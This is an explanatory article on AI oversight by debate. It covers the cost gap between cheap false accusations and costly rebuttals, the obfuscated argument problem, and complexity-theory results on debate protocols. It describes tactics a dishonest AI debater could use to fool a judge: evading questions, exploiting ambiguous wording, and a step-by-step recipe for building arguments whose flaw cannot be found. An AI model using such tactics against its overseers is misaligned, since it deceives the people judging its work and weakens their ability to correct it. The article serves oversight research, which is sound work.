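# Cheap accusation and costly rebuttal in AI oversight

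## Who accuses, who answers and what each step costs

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, and correcting them when they go wrong. A model can write thousands of lines of code or a long technical argument in minutes, but the person who has to approve the result may need days to read it, or may not be able to follow it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising a large amount of AI work with a small amount of human judgment.

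In many of these methods, a second party, usually another AI system, looks for faults, and a person rules only on the faults it reports. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known version in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human picks the winner. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

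Either side can lie, whether by defending bad work or by alleging faults that don't exist in good work. If a plausible false allegation takes almost no effort to make but hours to answer, a scheme that relies on allegations may reject good work or exhaust the people who run it.

### A code review with three parties

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system, the coder, writes a pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a program) that is too large for a person to review in full. A second system, the reviewer, alleges that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a library call, and disputes how the library behaves. The coder cites the documentation, and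 the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version. A human can quickly check the version without having read the pull request.

The reviewer is the accuser, and its allegation is a charge. The coder is the defender, and the human who looks up the version is the judge. Because the two sides kept narrowing the dispute, the judge had to check only one fact instead of a whole pull request. If the function was correct all along, the exchange would still go much the same way. The coder would still have to trace the code and read the documentation, and the reviewer could then bring a new charge against the next function.

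In flagging, the accuser is often a static analyser, a program that scans code for likely bugs without running it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied one at the Chinese company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. Developers there inspect every alarm, and when a developer decides that an alarm is false, a different reviewer inspects it again. The developer therefore answers the charge and the reviewer judges the answer. The second inspection is a sensible precaution against missed bugs, but it means that false alarms take more work to check than true ones.

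In monitoring, the accuser watches an agent's conduct. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an AI monitor that reviews completed sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents, including their internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. The agent is the defender, but its session is over, so the human reviewer has to reconstruct any innocent explanation and decide whether to believe it.

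### The price of a charge and the price of an answer

Making a charge, answering it and judging it are separate tasks, usually done by different parties. When an AI makes the charge, the cost is a model call. Du and colleagues measured a cost of $0.0011 to $0.12 for a language model to check whether an existing alarm was real. Raising an alarm is a different task, but it probably also costs a few cents. Human inspectors at Tencent took about ten minutes per inspection, and up to 20 minutes per alarm. These figures are estimates from interviews with five employees.

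In a hypothetical case with round numbers close to these, an AI reviewer makes 200 accusations against a large code change at 5 cents each, or $10 in total. The defender spends 20 minutes answering each one, or about 67 hours in all. At $60 an hour, the answers cost $4,000, which is 400 times as much as the accusations. In the Tencent data, 328 of 433 alarms were false, and answering those at 20 minutes each would take a similar amount of time, about 109 hours.

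In March 2026, Andrew Morton, who collects patches for the Linux kernel's memory-management code, proposed not to apply any patch until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko, an AI reviewer. Under this rule, even a false charge would block a patch until its author refuted it. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), another maintainer of that code, objected on the kernel mailing list that Sashiko "can just keep on generating this stuff indefinitely", with only its token budget as a limit. But in *Everyone insane or what?*, the kernel developer pbonzini (2026) reported that most of the developers he had exchanged views with found the rate of false charges acceptable, and compared the effort with that of answering a human maintainer's review. He recommended the tool to developers who want a second opinion on complex changes, though not yet to maintainers. Much of the disagreement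 may depend on who has to answer the charges.

The judge can have very little work to do even when the defender has a lot. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In one of their protocols, the defender writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the accuser points to a single step. The judge reads the accuser's pointer, then the output of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. With a million steps, the judge reads at most about 23 bits, while the defender has to write down a million values and the accuser has to find the bad one. The result assumes that the judge can check any single step mechanically, which is much less true of a sentence in a policy analysis than of a logic gate.

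### Many charges before a fallible judge

An accuser can also win without wearing anyone down. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. The rule is useful because it lets a short exchange about the most contested point stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments, but it also means that one wrong verdict can get sound work rejected.

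Suppose the judge wrongly upholds a false charge with probability *e*. Sound work survives one such charge with probability 1 − *e*. If the judge's errors are independent, it survives *k* of them with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so the accuser succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

If a judge wrongly upholds 2% of false charges, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% with 50 false charges and about 98% with 200. To hold that chance to 5% over 50 charges, the judge would have to err on no more than about one in a thousand. That much care takes time, which is also scarce. Irving and colleagues suggest saving human time by training a model to predict the human's verdicts, but *e* is then the model's error rate.

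That formula depends heavily on the independence assumption. Fifty variations on one mistaken complaint are closer to a single attempt than to fifty, because a judge who rejects one will probably reject the rest. But an accuser that observes the verdicts can learn which complaints this judge tends to uphold, and then the formula overstates the defender's chances. Stoakes notes that a second run of an AI reviewer often produces new objections, so new charges are not hard to find.

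The obvious protection is to limit *k*. Irving and colleagues do this in an example about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the accuser must name the *first* mistake. If the defender shows that the named step is sound, the accuser cannot move on to a later one, because it has already committed to where the first mistake is.

### Located charges and witnesses

In that example the accuser says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. This is a located charge, because it names the exact step. In an unlocated charge, the accuser says only that there is a mistake somewhere. If a proof has 1,000 steps, a judge assessing a located charge can go straight to one of them. For an unlocated charge, someone has to search the proof, which means checking about 500 steps on average if there is one flaw at a random place. If there is no flaw, the search covers all 1,000 steps,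 so a false unlocated charge takes the most work to refute by search.

Some charges come with a witness, meaning evidence that lets the judge check the charge without reading the whole work. The term comes from complexity theory, where a witness makes a "yes" answer quick to verify. If a function should add up a list of numbers, a reviewer might report that it returns 8 for the list 2, 3, 5. The judge can run the function on that list in a second. If it returns 10, the charge is false, and the defender has not had to do anything.

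An accusation can include a location or a witness without including both. A failing test shows that a program is wrong but may not show which line causes the error. A comment on a specific line may still take an expert an hour to assess. Stoakes complains that although Sashiko comments line by line, its reports are often so complicated that only someone with expertise can tell whether they matter.

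Whether an accuser locates the error or gives evidence depends on what it is rewarded for. *AI safety via debate* let both systems give the same answer, so that neither would have to attack a correct one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI-generated feedback, reports that later work treats a different form as standard. In that form, the second debater can earn its reward only by arguing that the first is wrong, so it gains nothing by conceding that the work is sound.

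### False charges and hidden flaws

Claims can take much less effort to make than to check, and this imbalance can help either the accuser or the defender. An accuser can easily make a false charge against sound work that takes a lot of effort to answer. A defender of unsound work can produce a long argument with a flaw that is very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered this second problem in trials with human debaters. They named it the obfuscated argument problem, in which the argument is wrong but neither side can locate the flaw with reasonable effort.

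A judge may be unable to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. In both cases the argument is long and complicated, the defender says it is probably fine, and the accuser says it contains an error but cannot say where. That accusation is a lie if the argument is sound, but it is the best an honest accuser can do if the argument is obfuscated. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of a sound argument passes and so does almost every step of an obfuscated one.

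Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. A rule that dismisses accusations that don't identify a faulty step protects sound work, but it also lets obfuscated arguments through, because no accuser can identify the bad step in them. Upholding such accusations would stop the obfuscated arguments but let any accuser easily defeat sound ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, but it rejects some sound arguments. In its example, a defender claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some conclusion. If the defender counts 66 in favour, at least 17 of those must be wrong before the majority disappears, so an accuser who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim. Ten checks will catch it about 95% of the time. If the defender counts only 50, a single bad paper overturns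 the conclusion, and the accuser would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets the accuser point out that the argument is this fragile, and the defender then loses, even when all 50 papers are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same drawback in prover-estimator debate, reasoning that their protocol should reject all arguments this fragile because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. That is defensible where accepting bad work would be a disaster.

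### Counting true and false charges

An accuser's precision is the share of its charges that are true, and its recall is the share of real faults that it charges. The base rate is how common real faults are among everything it examines.

Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 functions, of which 200 are faulty, a base rate of 2%. If it has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, it makes 160 correct accusations and 490 false ones, so its precision is about 25%. If the code improves until only 20 functions are faulty, the same reviewer, with the same recall and false positive rate, makes 16 correct accusations and 499 false ones, and its precision drops to about 3%. At 20 minutes per accusation, the improvement in the code raises the time people spend checking for each real fault they find from about 80 minutes to over ten hours.

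Precision also depends on whether one counts reviews or individual comments. Morton defended Sashiko with a tally of replies from patch authors, 22 of which said that the patch needed changes. Stoakes counted this as 22 of 35 reviews (63%) with *at least one* valid point, and estimated that only about half of the individual comments were valid. Authors have to answer the comments, so the lower figure is closer to their burden. The Tencent alarms have a precision of 24%, but their recall can't be calculated because the data leave out bugs that raised no alarm.

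An accuser could weigh these costs before making an accusation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer. The value of a finding is the probability that it is correct times the cost it would save, minus the cost of human checking, minus the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would lose someone two hours later, checking the finding takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another ten minutes. The finding is then worth reporting if it is more than about 23% likely to be correct. If the bug would lose only half an hour, the threshold rises to 75%.

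How sensitive a checker should be also depends on who receives its accusations. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive checker while a model is in training, when automated checks can pursue every possible mistake. For a reviewer that reports to people, they give up some recall to gain precision, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

### What would count as failure

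A scheme of this kind can fail by rejecting sound work or accepting unsound work. It can also use up the judge's time, and then a default has to decide the charges nobody examined. If those charges stand, as under Morton's rule, the scheme rejects sound work, and if they lapse, it accepts unsound work. Even without a formal default, a judge tired by too many false alerts may start dismissing them and so accept unsound work. Security staff call this alert fatigue.

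A test can easily miss a judge's tendency to reject sound work. A judge who upholds every charge would get a perfect score on a test set made up entirely of flawed answers. Only trials in which sound work faces false charges can measure how often the judge wrongly rejects it.

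## Trials with human debaters and the flaw that neither side can find

In Irving and colleagues' zero-sum debate game, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The verdicts are mainly used to train the systems. A system that has learned to expect an opponent who exposes its lies should answer honestly even when no debate follows, so people don't have to judge a debate for every question they ask.

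The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible when the lie is a false answer, because the opponent needs to find only one thing wrong with it. When the lie is a false accusation, the defender has to refute it, and the claim could easily fail.

### How the rules limit charges

The rules make it hard to switch arguments. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had suggested Hawaii instead of objecting to Bali, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska and a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. A debate therefore stays short, because it follows a single line through all the arguments the two sides could have made.

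The same principle applies to an accuser who names Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake in a huge proof. The defender gives reasons for the lemma, the accuser disputes one of them, and eventually they may disagree about only one inference. In the example, both sides accept that a mathematical object called the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. But the accuser denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that the accuser is wrong, and the accuser cannot switch to another lemma.

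Irving and colleagues measured the effect of making a lying debater commit to an answer, using a game about handwritten digits. Two programs, one of which had to lie about the digit, took turns revealing pixels of an image, and a classifier that saw only six pixels acted as judge. The honest program won 74% of games when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, and 89% when the liar had to name its false digit at the start.

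Competitive debating has nearly the opposite rule. A speaker loses credit for leaving any of the opponent's points unanswered, so speakers benefit from making many points quickly. Beth Barnes, who ran trials of debate at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that people in American policy debate talk at ridiculous speeds. In the debate game, one refuted point is enough to lose, so making ten false charges would give the accuser ten chances to be caught.

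Judges may find this rule unnatural. If a speaker makes one moving point and one misleading point, and the opponent exposes the misleading one, Irving and colleagues expect some judges to vote for the speaker anyway because of the moving one. The rule also needs an adjustment for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. In those cases, debaters must state their confidence in each piece, and an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated it.

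They also tried the game informally with people. Two players could see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see, and each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. Players who understood the game found it extremely difficult to lie. If the honest player said that a spot was the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. In the end one pixel could settle the matter, but most difficult questions don't have a single piece of evidence that a judge can check in this way.

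### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on questions without such a convenient check. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe physics debates in which people who knew the subject well stood in for highly capable AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less physics had to decide which debater was honest. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

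The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. In a later round, Barnes and Christiano gave prospective judges a short test and accepted only those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted careful readers who still needed the debaters' help.

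Dishonest debaters got away with flawed arguments mostly by evading questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and replied with another question. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections were still unanswered, and the honest debater often couldn't get them to look at the part of the argument that contained the mistake.

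Attacking wasn't always an advantage. A dishonest debater could break a problem down in a misleading way and then make claims about it that were each true. An honest debater who only attacked this argument seemed to do worse than one who also argued for their own answer. Barnes and colleagues therefore had both debaters argue for their own answer and attack the other's at the same time.

### Rules that pin a debater down

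They also gave the debate a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters make two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then list objections to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. The next round is entirely about one contested objection, and the judge decides the debate on the final round, which should concern something very narrow.

Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight). The dispute moves to the numbers up to 10, where the debater claims five primes instead of four. Suppose the debater supports this by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5 (giving 5 and 7), but then the debater has counted 5 twice. The debater can choose whichever meaning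 avoids the current objection. In the physics debates, the same thing happened with "the iceberg", which could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it.

The remedy is cross-examination. The people running a debate between AIs can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it gives a definite meaning, the opponent can attack that claim, and if several copies give different meanings, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes very little of the judge's time.

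Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes. The debaters could return to the point where the disputed word first appeared and replay the debate from there, or a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could answer the question.

Cross-examination works on accusers as well as defenders. It makes an accuser who calls a method "unsound" settle on what that means. But it can't make the accuser say where the mistake is, because "there is a mistake somewhere, and I don't know where" is a consistent answer.

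A losing debater also has little reason to hold back. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. If chance decides which debater picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets to pick, and the debate may never end. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, since a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

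Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters give up a small part of their score if they wanted to choose where the debate goes next. If neither offers to, the debate ends. If both offer, one of them, picked at random, gets to choose.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute. A debater loses one point for choosing a half and earns 100 for exposing a flaw. An accuser who knows where the flaw is needs ten rounds and gains 90 points overall. A liar who attacks a sound argument can also go ten rounds, but finds no flaw and loses ten points. The judge doesn't have to guess which of two unfamiliar claims to examine, because the debaters know, and only one of them expects to recover the lost points.

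They also changed the scoring for claims that are only probable. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead used a score based on the logarithm of that probability. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 on the honest one for each of the 98 true claims but loses about 5.3 for each of the two false ones, and so ends up well behind.

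### Building an argument with a hidden flaw

Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed evasion and ambiguity by changing the rules, but it couldn't fix another problem that way. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes had played both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from each, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault, even though she had made the argument herself.

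Barnes and Christiano illustrate the structure of such arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters know that it is not prime but don't know its factors. The honest debater shows that a standard test classifies the number as composite, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and that it has none larger than X. Together these claims imply that it has no prime factors at all.

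At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater can't reliably say which, because anyone who could keep identifying the false claim could use the answers to find the factors. If the honest debater attacks a claim at random, the dishonest debater can divide the remaining range again, and repeated random choices are very unlikely to lead to a factor.

The trick doesn't depend on cryptography. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending an answer that may be false:

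1. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it is substantial enough to support the answer if you assume it when it is false.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Repeat the process for whatever you now have to defend.

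After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false things that the answer follows easily.

They also give a version in formal logic, where one can count the flaws exactly. Let F be a statement that both debaters know to be false, and A a statement that neither can decide. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims:

A, and A ⇒ F.

The arrow means "if … then", and such a statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, and if A is false, the false claim is A itself. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which.

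To defend these two claims, the debater brings in two more undecided statements, B and C, and makes four claims:

B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, which together support A;

C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F), which together support A ⇒ F.

If A is true, both claims in the first line are true whatever B is. In the second line, the first claim is false if C is true, and the second is false if C is false. If A is false, both claims in the second line are true and one claim in the first is false. So there is still exactly one false claim, now among four. After ten rounds it is one among 1,024, and after 20 it is one among more than a million.

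Payments for choosing where to continue don't help here. With the amounts above, an accuser who knows where the flaw is comes out ahead, but one who knows only that one of the 1,024 claims is false has to guess at each of the ten halvings, and so reaches the false claim about once in 1,024 attempts. It wins about a tenth of a point on average and pays ten, for an average loss of 9.9 points. A liar who attacks a sound argument loses ten, so the payments barely distinguish a liar from an honest accuser who can't find the flaw.

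### The same charge against a sound argument

An honest accuser facing an obfuscated argument has to claim that some step is wrong without saying which, and a dishonest accuser can make the same claim about a long, sound argument. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater can say that its own argument shows RSA-2048 has no factors, so some step in the honest proof must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano describe the two situations as almost symmetrical.

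The judge can learn very little from spot checks. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that an argument of 1,024 claims is sound or that it contains one false claim. The judge checks 50 claims at random and finds nothing wrong. That result is certain if the argument is sound and about 95% likely if it isn't, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to just 51%. To become 95% confident, the judge would have to check about 970 claims, which is nearly the whole argument.

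An accuser can do even better by doubting every step a little. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments as a tree of claims, and each tree already had around 30 claims. The two debaters hardly disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches. In their largest disagreement, one gave a claim a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave it 96%.

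If 30 independent claims each have a 4% chance of being false, there is only a 29% chance that all of them are true. An accuser who spreads doubt in this way never has to allege a definite mistake, and the defender can't answer by proving just one step. The judge also has to be extremely confident to side with the defender. Under the logarithmic score, if the defender gives a claim a 99.9% probability and the accuser gives it 96%, even a judge who is 98% sure of the claim should favour the accuser. In their examples, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

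The defender is best protected when the judge has reason to believe that the accuser would have found any mistake. If the judge starts with a 50% chance that there is a mistake and believes the accuser finds 90% of mistakes, the accuser's failure to name one lowers that chance to about 9%. If the accuser finds only 5% of them, the chance stays at about 49%. So when an accuser says there is a mistake but can't locate it, the judge may be right to dismiss the charge in one field and take it seriously in another.

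The defender has to convince the judge of that success rate, which may be impossible. The defender may not know the rate, or may know it only from long experience with similar problems. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge who knows no physics wouldn't know what a reasonable argument looks like in any part of the subject.

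### Doubts about the RSA example

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would really defeat debate, because here the defender can meet this requirement. A judge can learn that factoring large numbers is very hard and that checking a proof about a primality test is comparatively easy. An accuser who can't find a mistake in the proof therefore probably has no case, whereas a debater who can't name a factor may well be right that one exists. One reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't simply verify every step of the honest proof. The judge probably could if the test were simple, since the easiest one relies on a theorem of Fermat whose proof is shorter than a page.

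The example also depends on factoring being hard, and AI research has made that assumption less safe. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, in September 2026, but that RSA-2048 remained out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but 2,048-bit keys were still secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected rumours of a practical fast method for factoring, according to *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (EconoTimes, 2026).

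On 5 December, however, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so the public can't tell whether factoring is involved. Nobody has yet published a way to factor RSA-2048 on an ordinary computer. If somebody does, the honest debater can name the false claim and the dishonest argument will fail. This wouldn't affect the physics arguments, which don't rely on factoring.

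### How much evidence the trials provide

The physics arguments are better evidence than the RSA example, but there isn't much of it. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can make arguments whose flaw neither side can find. The team had written several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone who practised could get good at writing them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

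A handful of debates can show that a set of rules fails. If a dishonest debater keeps escaping defeat under a rule, the rule needs changing, and it hardly matters whether that happens in 20% or 60% of debates. The team used its trials this way and quickly found real problems. The trials can't show how common obfuscated arguments are or how well they would work against specialists. Nor can they show how often a judge would reject a sound argument because the opponent claimed it had a flaw without locating it, since the team published no such rate. The case that false charges are dangerous here is a good one, but it rests mainly on the similarity between the two situations rather than on measurement.

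It would not be very reassuring either if human debaters had failed to exploit the weakness. People may not be naturally good at inventing hundreds of plausible claims that are each about as likely to be true as false, but an AI system trained on many debates might become very good at it.

The team had planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped these comparisons to test new rules faster. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes later work by researchers who hired half of New York University's debate team and made a similar comparison, between debate and consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. This comparison can show whether adding an opponent helps the judge. But the questions were about a story that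 only the debaters could read, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. An accuser in that setting can easily support an accusation with a quotation, so even a good result would be weak evidence about accusations made without such support.

### Possible ways out

The physics puzzles may exaggerate the problem. The book's puzzles are tricky by design, and a person who can solve one may still be unable to judge a different approach to it. A physicist who practised on such puzzles for a few weeks might learn to find the flaws, and the judge would then have good reason to dismiss an alleged flaw that such a physicist couldn't locate. This is a fair reason not to generalize from a few puzzles, but the problem may still arise with advanced AI. People will want to ask AI systems questions at the limit of what those systems understand, and the systems, like the OpenAI debaters,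 may then be unable to find the flaw in an argument.

Experiments are a more promising answer. A defender who says that the water level in a glass stays the same when floating ice melts can melt an ice cube and show it. The judge can then ignore both the obfuscated argument and the charge that it has a flaw somewhere. The OpenAI trials left this option out. Barnes and colleagues avoided a question about the behaviour of a slinky because videos showed the answer but nobody on the team could explain it. Allowing predictions and tests would make debate much stronger where tests are easy and safe. It wouldn't help with a plan that would do irreversible harm if the defender were wrong.

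Debate could also have a more modest goal. Barnes and Christiano hoped to learn everything a model knows, which no one manages even with a cooperative human expert. To prevent disasters, it might be enough for an accuser to identify a specific harmful consequence of a plan, which would make many accusations easier to check. But an accuser could still claim that a plan is dangerous in a way it can't specify, and a cautious judge would find that hard to dismiss.

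Readers of their post made two further suggestions. The first was to hold a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may come from a sense, built up by solving many problems, that one approach is messier than another, and this is very hard to justify to a layperson. The second was to have both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and let each quote the other's, so that an accuser would have to point to a contradiction or an unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was supposed to handle much longer ones.

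Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument has to be small enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many mistakes. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. To use debate for those decisions, researchers would have to identify a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws.

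## Proofs about which arguments debate can judge

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, offers one way to look for such a class. Researchers write down exact rules for a debate, replace the human judge with a simple procedure and prove which side can win. They call a protocol complete if a defender with a right answer can win whatever the accuser alleges. False charges that are easy to make can put this out of the defender's reach. A protocol is sound if an honest accuser can beat any defender with a wrong answer, which obfuscated arguments can prevent.

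### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in 2018. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater proposes a solution, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each further exchange of argument and counterargument extends the range. With a polynomial number of exchanges, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is one such problem. A novice can't evaluate a professional's move but can count the score once two perfect players have finished the game.

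Counting primes shows how the proof works. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576). Suppose the defender claims 82,026. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to the claimed total, so at least one is wrong, and the accuser points to it. The defender then splits that half, and after 20 halvings the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

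A false charge fails under these rules, but answering it still takes computation. If the total is right, the accuser can choose halves by tossing a coin, while the defender must compute an exact new count after every toss. For numbers with 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite needs about 2^100 steps for one count.

The proof doesn't account for this effort because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Under the same assumption, the obfuscated argument problem doesn't arise, since an accuser with unlimited power can always work out which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

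Debate can work with little of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if debate can decide a question, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits roughly proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. The defender writes out the judge's computation, and the accuser points to one step of it. But this proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how much computation the debaters would need in practice.

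### Honest debaters on a budget

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limited the honest side to a realistic amount of computing. They considered tasks that a person could in principle check by following a long list of steps. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws and combines the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment, which they represented as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step.

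The defender writes out the whole task, including its prediction of what a human would say at each point that calls for judgment. The accuser points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of *T* steps, the honest side needs about *T* log *T* steps of computation, not much more than the task itself takes. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

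This deals with false charges very well. The accuser can only challenge a specific step, the defender has already written down the answer, and the accuser loses if the step is right.

Human raters don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol lets the defender state probabilities. Suppose the defender leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If the accuser disputes this, raters examine the study, and the defender wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. With this version, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates. Taking the majority verdict of about 65 independent debates would raise that to 95%.

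This version works only if small changes in the raters' answers can't add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*. If no answer's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments depends on *K* and not on the length of the task, but it can still be enormous. With *K* = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples to check one disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses other constants, so this figure only illustrates how large the number can be.

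Human judges take part only in training. When people use the trained system, they trust the defender's answer unless the accuser objects, and nobody examines the objection. The accuser should have learned during training that false accusations lose, but if it hasn't, each false accusation blocks a sound answer.

The main drawback is that the defender has to write everything out. For a large code change, the defender would have to document every piece in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. A model may have learned a shortcut with few steps from its training data, while the version a person could check might be about as long as the training data.

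The defender can write less by giving a short version of the argument and expanding only the step that the accuser disputes. If an argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a human can check, the defender writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the accuser then has to find a false step among steps that neither side may be able to evaluate, which is the obfuscated argument problem again.

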